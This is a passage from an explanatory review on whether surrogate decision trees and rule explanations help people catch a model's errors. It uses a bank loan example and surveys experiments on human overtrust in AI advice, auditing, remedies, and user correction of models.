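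The officer also can't tell from a surrogate whether the omission is in the tree or the network. The network may refuse the loan of 900,000 even though the tree approves it.

Very few studies directly test whether surrogate trees or rule lists help people catch a model's mistakes. Bastani and colleagues studied trees, rule lists and rule sets, but they told participants that the models might not match reality and asked them to ignore any such problems, so the study could not test whether people find errors. *RuleMatrix* (2018) presents a display of rules extracted from a neural network for diabetes. Nine participants used it to answer questions about a list of 20 rules. The study mainly tested whether they understood the display and the network's behaviour, so it doesn't show whether they would overrule the network when it was wrong.

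More recent experiments have measured how people respond to wrong advice, but they used written explanations instead of trees. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people accepted right advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. Explanations did not help them reject wrong advice, which they overrode 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. In an exploratory analysis in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model increased people's reliance on an AI, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong.

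In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), as in experiment 3, people answered before they saw the AI's suggestion. Among participants without AI experience who saw text explanations, 76.7% switched when they were wrong and the AI was right. Almost as many, 73.3%, switched when they were right and the AI was wrong. So giving an answer first doesn't guarantee that people will stick to it when the advice is bad. These results make it less likely that the findings of the apartment experiments were specific to regression coefficients, but a study with trees could still turn out differently.

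### The case for showing how a model works

Visible coefficients did help the researchers find the model's mistake. They saw that the regression would put an unreasonable value on extra bathrooms if nothing else changed, and used this to design the strange apartments. Finding this fault by trial and error in a black-box model would have taken longer. The researchers also note that courts may need to check a model for forbidden information such as race, and that people may be more willing to use a simple model.

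Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, goes further and argues that such decisions should use models simple enough to understand from the start. On this view, a surrogate is a poor substitute for such a model because it can't match the black-box model everywhere. If it did, the black-box model would be unnecessary. If the surrogate is wrong about the model in a tenth of cases and readers don't know which, they can't rely on it. Anyone looking for faults must also check two models instead of one.

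The usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate. Rudin replies that for tabular data with meaningful features, the difference is often small or absent. The main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that uses more than 130 factors and that US courts use to estimate whether people will commit further crimes. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

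A short model also leaves fewer chances for data-entry mistakes. If staff enter each factor wrongly 1% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake in 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. With only age, sex and earlier offences to enter, the chance is about 3%, and a judge can quickly check all three against the file.

Rudin also argues that a transparent model lets people see what it leaves out. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and many judges may not know this. If they could see the model, they would know to consider the crime's seriousness themselves.

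The apartment experiments give reason to doubt this last argument. In experiment 4, people who saw the two coefficients could tell that the model gave no weight to bedrooms, yet they corrected it less than people who could not see the coefficients. Judges, however, are trained, and they are less likely to overlook a serious crime than an online participant is to overlook an odd floor plan. Rudin supports the argument with examples and comparisons of accuracy, not experiments on users, so it remains unclear whether professionals would notice what a model leaves out.

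Rudin's case for simple models doesn't depend entirely on whether they help people catch mistakes. If three rules are as accurate as a secret tool with 130 factors, courts have other good reasons to prefer the rules, including the ability to check and challenge them. Rudin admits that building such models can take much more expertise and computing time. A bank that can't find a simple model that is accurate enough still has to decide what a surrogate of the complex one is good for.

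### Auditing in advance and catching errors case by case

The researchers who found the bathroom problem were *auditing* the model, which means examining it to decide whether to use, repair or reject it before people rely on it. The participants who missed the problem were trying to catch errors case by case, which means deciding whether a particular output is wrong while using the model.

| | Auditing in advance | Catching errors case by case |
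|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the model follow a rule that makes no sense? | Is this output wrong? |
| Usual conditions | Time to study the whole model and invent test cases | One real case, often with little time |
| Most useful information | The model's rules and its outputs on unusual cases | Facts about the case that the model lacks or misuses |
| Measure of success | Share of known faults found, and number of false alarms | Wrong outputs overridden, and right outputs accepted |

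An auditor who reads the whole loan tree can see that it never checks the size of the loan for people with good incomes. The auditor can then run the network on applications for 100,000, 900,000 and 5 million to find out whether it has the same fault. If it does, fixing the network once prevents the error in all later decisions. An officer who sees only the path for one applicant lacks this overview and has no time to run such tests.

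The evidence that auditing can find real faults comes mainly from individual cases. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, Rudin and colleagues found that performance differed by at most 1% between algorithms. Interpreting the models helped the team correct problems in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, which improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did.

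Auditing a model through a surrogate is risky because the surrogate can hide bias or raise a false alarm. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail study, law students mostly accepted a biased model when a surrogate hid the features they objected to. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's outputs, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin points out that COMPAS may not use race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history, and a linear surrogate could fail to separate the effects of these factors. An auditor should therefore use a surrogate to find possible problems, then test for them in the model itself.

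Staff who use a model every day may not audit it even if they can. *Sibyl* (2021) reports on screeners who used a model in high-stakes work. The researchers saw no sign that the screeners used explanations to correct the model's logic, and screeners asked only once how the model worked in any detail. The screeners had very little time and analysed every case themselves, using the model only as an extra flag. They tended to ignore the model when they disagreed with its prediction. Their own analysis gave them a basis for rejecting a bad prediction, much as the first estimates may have done in experiment 3.

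A bank can test both uses of a surrogate with the same planted fault. Researchers could alter a copy of the network so that it approves loans of any size to people with good incomes and low debts. They would give experienced staff, acting as auditors, an afternoon to run the altered network on invented applicants, but give only some of them the tree. They would then count how many people in each group find the fault and how many report faults that don't exist. Meanwhile, loan officers would decide a series of applications, including a few that the fault affects, with or without the tree. If the tree helps the auditors but makes the officers miss more bad loans, the bank should give it only to the auditors.

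## Measuring overtrust and testing remedies

A tree can make a network look sensible, which may lead loan officers to accept more of its outputs, both right and wrong. To show that the tree causes overtrust, or that some remedy reduces it, a study has to include cases that the network gets wrong and compare officers who see the tree with officers who don't.

### The three groups a study needs

A study that measures overtrust should have one group decide alone, one see the network's outputs, and one see both the outputs and the tree. For example, a researcher could add officers who work alone to the invented test of 100 applications, in which the network is right on 80 and wrong on 20.

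| Correct decisions | No advice | Outputs only | Outputs and tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the network is right | 58 of 80 | 68 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Where the network is wrong | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Overall | 70 of 100 | 76 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

On the 20 applications that the network gets wrong, officers working alone make 8 mistakes and officers who see the outputs make 12, so the advice accounts for about four mistakes. The tree adds another four. Without the group that works alone, the advice would seem to have caused all 12. Accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, and the outputs alone account for six of those ten points, but the whole rise would seem to come from the tree if no group saw only the outputs.

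Papers often report only how often people followed the advice (A) and how often their decisions were right (C). For yes-or-no decisions, a reader who also knows the share of test cases on which the model was right, p, can recover the share of right outputs that people accepted, h, and the share of wrong ones that they overrode, k:

h = (A + C − (1 − p)) / 2p

k = 1/2 + (C − A) / (2(1 − p))

For the group with the tree, A is 92% and C is 80%, so h is 95% and k is 20%, as in the table.

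A medical diagnosis experiment reported by DHInsights shows why both rates matter. Lay people received advice from an AI, sometimes with an explanation written by a language model. When the AI was right, advice with an explanation improved accuracy by 13.4%, more than the AI's answer alone did. When the AI was wrong, advice with an explanation lowered accuracy by 21.1%, compared with 14.6% for the answer alone. The explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether or not it was right, so a study that included only correct advice would have found only the benefit.

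Session length may also affect the result. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, point out that most experiments give people a long series of decisions, which could make them complacent in a way many real situations would not. A researcher can put the cases in random order and compare k in the first and last thirds of the session. If k falls by the same amount with and without the tree, the tree is probably not what made people less careful.

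### People deciding with rules in view

Van der Waa, Nieuwburg, Cremers and colleagues (2021) tested if-then rules as explanations for insulin advice. A fictional system recommended a higher or lower dose than usual for a person with type 1 diabetes, based on factors such as sleep, exercise and temperature. One group saw the rule behind each recommendation, another saw an example of a similar situation, and a third saw only the recommendation. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves rather than generating them with a surrogate or any other explanation method.

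The first experiment tested how well 45 people understood the system. After 18 practice situations, participants predicted the system's advice in 30 new ones and picked the factor that decided it. People who had seen rules were better at picking the factor (p < 0.001), but did not predict the advice significantly better than the others (p = 0.26). They still rated their understanding higher than people without explanations did. Across all participants, these ratings did not correlate with how well people predicted the advice (r = −0.01). The task may have been too intuitive to show a benefit, since even people without explanations picked the right factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

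In the second experiment, 45 new people made the decisions themselves. The system's advice was right only two-thirds of the time because some of its thresholds were wrong. For example, it should have raised the dose whenever the temperature was above 26°C, but it did so only above 31°C. Participants first made 18 practice decisions with feedback, so they could learn where the advice failed, and then made 30 more.

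People who saw rules or examples along with the advice followed it more often than people who saw only the advice (p = 0.049 for rules, p < 0.001 for examples), but the number of correct decisions did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.19). When the advice is right two-thirds of the time, the share of wrong recommendations that people override is k = 0.5 + 1.5 × (C − A), where C is the share of decisions that are correct and A is the share that agree with the advice. If an explanation raised agreement by 10 percentage points and left accuracy unchanged, k would therefore fall by 15 points.

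The result for rules is fragile. Each group had only 15 people, and the reported p-value excludes one person in the rules group who followed just a third of the advice. Van der Waa and colleagues note that this affected the outcome. They also treat following the advice more than 66.7% of the time as a sign of too much persuasion, but a person who can't tell right advice from wrong does best by always following it. Because every group got advice, the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without it.

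Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, included all three groups. They recruited 300 people on Mechanical Turk and assigned 50 to each of six conditions. Half used census data to judge whether a person's income was high or low, and the other half judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. On each task, one group decided alone, one saw an AI's prediction, and one saw the prediction with an if-then rule from Anchor. Everyone made 50 decisions and was told after each one whether it was right.

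On the income task, where the AI was right about 84% of the time, people who saw its prediction did better than people working alone (p < 0.01), as did people who saw both the prediction and the rule (p < 0.001). Adding the rule did not significantly change the benefit (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, where the AI was right about 69% of the time, no group did significantly better than another. People followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some sense of its errors, but the rules did not significantly improve that sense or raise overall agreement with the AI.

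Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the prediction-only group, researchers could have concluded that explanations improve decisions. On the income task, they would have seen that people shown the rules did clearly better than people working alone, and they would have credited the rules with the gain.

Only 14 of the 200 people who saw the AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI on the same cases, and only four of them had seen rules. But the study can't rule out a small benefit from rules. Accuracy among people who judged defendants alone had a standard deviation of about nine points. If the other groups had a similar spread, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of 50 people is about 3.6 points either way.

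Neither experiment showed that rules help people decide. Their results differ on whether rules raise agreement with the model, and Alufaisan and colleagues' null result is the better guide for rules about single outputs because their sample was larger. Neither experiment tested a surrogate of the whole model, which would also let people see how the model treats other cases.

### One model shown as rules or as a score

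The form of a model can affect how much people rely on it even when the outputs are identical. Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman (2024), in *What do we even know about interpretability?*, showed people the same model either as logical rules joined by "or" or as a score. Part of the bank's rule set illustrates how this is possible:

- **Rules:** approve if income is at least 40,000 and debts are at most 40% of income, or if income is at least 40,000 and the applicant has been at least 5 years in the job. Otherwise refuse.
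- **Score:** give 2 points for an income of at least 40,000, 1 point for debts of at most 40% of income, and 1 point for at least 5 years in the job. Approve with 3 points or more.

Both versions approve the same applicants. For example, someone with low debts and a long-held job but a low income gets only 2 points and fits neither rule.

In the experiment, people relied more on the score than on the rules, and made more costly errors with it. When the researchers made the score look more complicated with non-integer coefficients, people behaved much as they had with the rules. The bank's score, for example, could use 1.9, 1.3 and 1.2 points and still require a total of 3 without changing any decision. The simple score may have encouraged people to accept the total without thinking about the applicant.

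This doesn't mean a bank should make its displays harder to read, because awkward numbers could also lead officers to reject correct outputs, and a surrogate that people misread is a poor guide to the network. Measuring h and k separately for each format would be more useful.

A companion experiment, *On Interpretability and Overreliance* (2024), compared a black-box model with interpretable ones, accounting for people's prior beliefs. It measured people's reliance against what would have been rational given the information they had. Interpretable models could still lead to overreliance, and the amount varied between models that seemed equally easy to interpret. This agrees with the apartment experiments, in which showing people the coefficients sometimes made them correct the model less.

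### The illusion of understanding

People may accept a wrong output because they think they understand the model better than they do. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested whether readers notice what an explanation leaves out. They asked 200 people in the UK about models that predicted the risk of chronic disease. About half saw explanations of a decision tree and half of a logistic regression.

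Each participant saw four kinds of explanation. One was the model itself, drawn as a tree or written as an equation with a table of coefficients. The others were a chart of each feature's overall importance, a map of how the output changed with two features, and a counterfactual explanation. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that they could show to be true or false from the explanation and one that they couldn't. They could answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer", and "cannot infer" was always the correct answer for the second statement.

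| Explanation | Correct on what it showed | Correct on what it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two features | 85% | About 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | About 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | About 27% |

The approximate figures come from the paper's regression coefficients. Guessing among three answers would be correct 33% of the time, so people mostly did worse than chance at recognising when an explanation did not give enough information to answer a question. People most often read too much into the two explanations they understood best.

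Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had answered correctly. With the model itself and with feature importance, people who wrongly thought they could judge the unsettled statement were more confident than people who answered correctly. With the other two explanations, there was no significant difference in confidence.

Only the row for the model itself includes people who saw a tree, and it combines them with people who saw an equation. But across all four explanations, people who worked with the decision tree were significantly worse at recognising what was missing than people who worked with the regression. Xuan and colleagues suggest that people misread a model more when it looks easy to understand.

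People also tended to assume that the feature at the root of the tree was the most important. In the invented loan tree, income is at the root. If 95% of applicants earn at least 40,000, the income test sends nearly everyone down the same branch, and debts and time in the job decide most cases. A loan officer who thinks the network's decisions depend mainly on income may stop checking after seeing a high income.

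These explanations described their models exactly. A surrogate leaves out more, because it also doesn't show where the model behaves differently. A study could ask loan officers whether the statement "The network ignores the applicant's age" is true, false or impossible to judge from the surrogate tree. The tree contains no test on age, but the network may still use it, since a surrogate can omit features that the model uses. An officer who answers "true" with great confidence has an illusion of understanding that ordinary questions about the tree would not reveal.

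Interpretability tools can also mislead professionals. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, ran a preregistered experiment with 119 machine learning practitioners. Those with access to interpretability tools spent a fifth as much time on the task and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. The researchers explain this by bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. The result concerns interpretability tools in general, so it is only indirect evidence about surrogate trees.

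*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022), a theoretical paper, predicts when an illusion of understanding is most likely. It argues that people become more confident when an explanation matches what they already believe, even if the match is no evidence that the output is right, and less confident when there is little overlap. A study with trees could test this by including some network errors where the tree's path uses features that officers consider important, such as debts, and others where it uses features they consider odd. If the theory is right, officers should override fewer errors of the first kind when they can see the tree.

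### Making people think before they accept

Some remedies make it harder to accept an output without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of these with 199 participants. Depending on the design, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, saw its suggestion only if they asked for it, or had to wait for it. The comparison groups either had no AI or saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately.

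The three designs reduced overtrust compared with the ordinary explanations, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. On average, the benefits were greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. A bank that used one of these designs could therefore help its most reflective officers and do little for the others, so a study should report how the effect varies between people as well as the average.

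The apartment experiments also support asking for a first answer, since the disadvantage of visible coefficients disappeared when people had already estimated every price. But people can cling to a first answer that is worse than the model's. Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, with 609 people acting as bread shop managers. In each round, participants chose how many loaves to order before they knew the demand. For 30 rounds, most then saw an AI's recommendation and could adopt it or keep their own number.

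Only 8.5% of participants earned more than the AI, and participants could have earned about 10% more on average by always following its recommendations. Yet they followed them in only 43% of rounds.

| What people knew about the AI | Recommendations adopted |
|---|---|
| General information only | 45.2% |
| Why it made its recommendations | 46.5% |
| How it calculated them, step by step in a decision tree format | 39.9% |
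| Both why and how | 35.7% |
| A running comparison of its profits with their own | 48.2% |

People who saw the steps of the calculation used the AI less than people with only general information, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07). The difference was significant for people who saw both kinds of explanation (p = 0.015). Altintas and colleagues suggest that people who saw the steps thought they could do the calculation better themselves. Showing how a model works can therefore cause people to reject good advice as well as accept bad advice. No group saw the recommendation before choosing, so the experiment can't show how much people's first answers contributed.

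The study also gives a reason not to measure overtrust with questionnaires, because people reported less trust in the condition where they followed the AI more. When demand varied widely, they adopted 48.3% of recommendations and rated their trust in the AI at 3.8 out of 7. When demand was steadier, they adopted only 37.5% but rated their trust at 4.8.

Showing the tree only on request seems to take less of officers' time than other remedies, because those who don't need it can skip it, but there is little direct evidence for this remedy. The on-request design in *To Trust or to Think* withheld the AI's suggestion as well as the explanation, so it didn't test what happens when officers always see the output but must click to see the tree. Officers might rarely click, since the screeners in *Sibyl* showed little interest in how their model worked.

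A study of this remedy should compare everyone who had the button with everyone who didn't. Comparing officers who click with those who don't would mix up the effect of the tree with other differences, since officers who click may be more careful to begin with or may click mostly on difficult cases.

Any of these steps can reduce overtrust but make the bank's decisions worse overall. Suppose that asking for a first answer raises k from 20% to 40% among officers with the tree, and lowers h from 95% to 85%. If the network is right on 80 of 100 cases, officers catch four more errors but reject eight more right outputs, so they make four fewer correct decisions. The step is worthwhile only if catching an error saves the bank more than twice what it loses when an officer rejects a right output. That may be true if most of the errors are large loans to people who will default. The researcher should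 also record the extra time per decision, because the step adds time to every case, including those the network gets right.

### Making checks worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people choose whether to engage with an explanation, so overtrust is not an inevitable result of how they think. In their experiments, they found situations in which explanations reduce overtrust. This suggests making checks more rewarding instead of just slowing people down.

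A rough calculation shows why a busy officer might skip the tree. Suppose the network is wrong on 10% of applications, and reading the path takes 30 seconds and reveals one error in four. The officer then has to check 40 applications, which takes 20 minutes, to catch one error. In the invented set of 1,000 applications, the network was wrong on 60 of the 100 cases where it disagreed with its surrogate. If the officer checks only those cases, at the same detection rate, catching an error takes about seven checks, or a little over three minutes.

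A bank could therefore warn officers and ask for a written reason only when the tree and the network disagree. No warning would appear for the 40 errors on which they agree, and officers might start to assume that any application without a warning is safe. A study of the warning should report k separately for cases with and without it. If k falls on the cases without a warning, the remedy has shifted some of the overtrust to those cases.

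Checking also requires some knowledge of the right answer. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found that explanations based on features reduced overtrust on easy decisions but not on hard ones. Those explanations weren't rules, but a tree may have the same limit. An officer can use a tree to catch a plainly absurd loan but may learn nothing from it about a borderline one. Researchers should classify the network's errors as easy or hard before the study, for instance by how often officers without advice get those cases right, and then report k for each group.

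Changing the kind of explanation does not dependably reduce overtrust either. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), feature-based explanations increased overtrust, while example-based ones led to better decisions. In van der Waa and colleagues' insulin experiment, examples made people follow the advice more without clearly improving their decisions. The 2023 paper attributes its result to intuition: people overrode the AI when they had their own sense of the outcome, of which features mattered, or of the AI's limits. Examples may help only when people know enough about the subject to have such intuitions, and the participants in the insulin experiment had no special knowledge of diabetes.

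### Letting people correct the model

If officers keep overriding the same mistake, it would be better to fix the model. Editing a surrogate does not change the network's decisions, because the surrogate only describes them. This is so even though trees and rules seem well suited to correction, since a person who spots a bad test can change it without changing the rest.

Suppose 30 of the bank's 1,000 applicants have good incomes and low debts and ask for very large loans. The network and the tree both approve all 30. An officer then adds a test to the tree so that it refuses loans of this size. The tree now disagrees with the network on 30 more cases, so its fidelity falls from 90% to 87%. The bank still makes all 30 loans because the network has not changed.

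One way to make the edit affect decisions is to put the user's rules in a layer on top of the model's predictions, as Daly and colleagues do in *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (2021). Users see the model's behaviour as logical rules, and their changes to those rules take effect at once, without retraining. In the bank's case, the officer's new rule would refuse the 30 loans whatever the network's output. If 18 of these applicants would have defaulted, the rule removes 18 errors and adds 12, for a net gain of six. The layer would still apply the rule if it added more errors than it removed.

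The bank could instead retrain the network on cases that show the right answer for very large loans. This might teach it a more precise limit than the officer's rule, but could also change its outputs on unrelated applications. The researcher should run the old and new networks on the same held-out cases to look for such changes, then fit a new tree, because the old one describes the network before retraining. The bank could also replace the network with the edited tree, if the tree is accurate enough. Officers would then be editing the model that makes the decisions.

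So far, we have learned more from experiments about how people read trees for editing than about whether their edits help. Estivill-Castro, Gilmore and Hexel (2022), in *Interpretable Decisions Trees via Human-in-the-Loop-Learning*, tested a system in which a person and an algorithm build a decision tree together. The trees were classifiers learned from data, not surrogates. The 104 participants worked in science or technology, had a degree and could program.

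In one task, participants estimated how accurate a tree was and picked the leaf most in need of another split. Some saw nodes coloured to show their mix of classes. The colours cut the average time for estimating accuracy from 80 seconds to 49 but did not improve the estimates, which were off by an average of 18 or 19 percentage points with or without them. Someone editing a tree should therefore see its measured accuracy after each change rather than have to judge it by eye.

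In another task, participants decided whether a case would reach a particular leaf. Those with an ordinary tree were right 77.5% of the time and took 24 seconds. Others saw only the path to that leaf, drawn as a row of vertical scales with the accepted range marked on each and the case shown as a line across them. They were right 86.7% of the time and took 6.7 seconds. The new display may have helped partly because people with the ordinary tree had to trace the path themselves. It would suit an officer who wants to know which applicants a rule affects before changing it.

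Finally, participants watched videos of people building trees with this system and with an older one, and 79.8% preferred the new system. The participants built no trees themselves, so the study can't show whether the system helps people build better ones. Estivill-Castro and colleagues found almost no earlier experiments on how effective this kind of cooperation is, and the largest they cite had 50 participants.

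To test whether a surrogate helps people correct a network, a researcher could give two groups of experienced officers the same amount of time and the same examples of the network's mistakes. Both groups would write rules for a layer on top of the network, but only one would see the surrogate tree. The researcher would then apply each officer's rules to held-out applications and count the errors they remove and add. The researcher would also test rules written by an algorithm from the same examples, to see whether the officers contributed anything the data did not already contain.

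The officers should also decide some new applications with the corrected network, and so should colleagues who had no part in correcting it. People who have repaired a model may know its weak points better, or may trust it more because they worked on it. To distinguish these effects, the new applications must include some that the corrected network still gets wrong.
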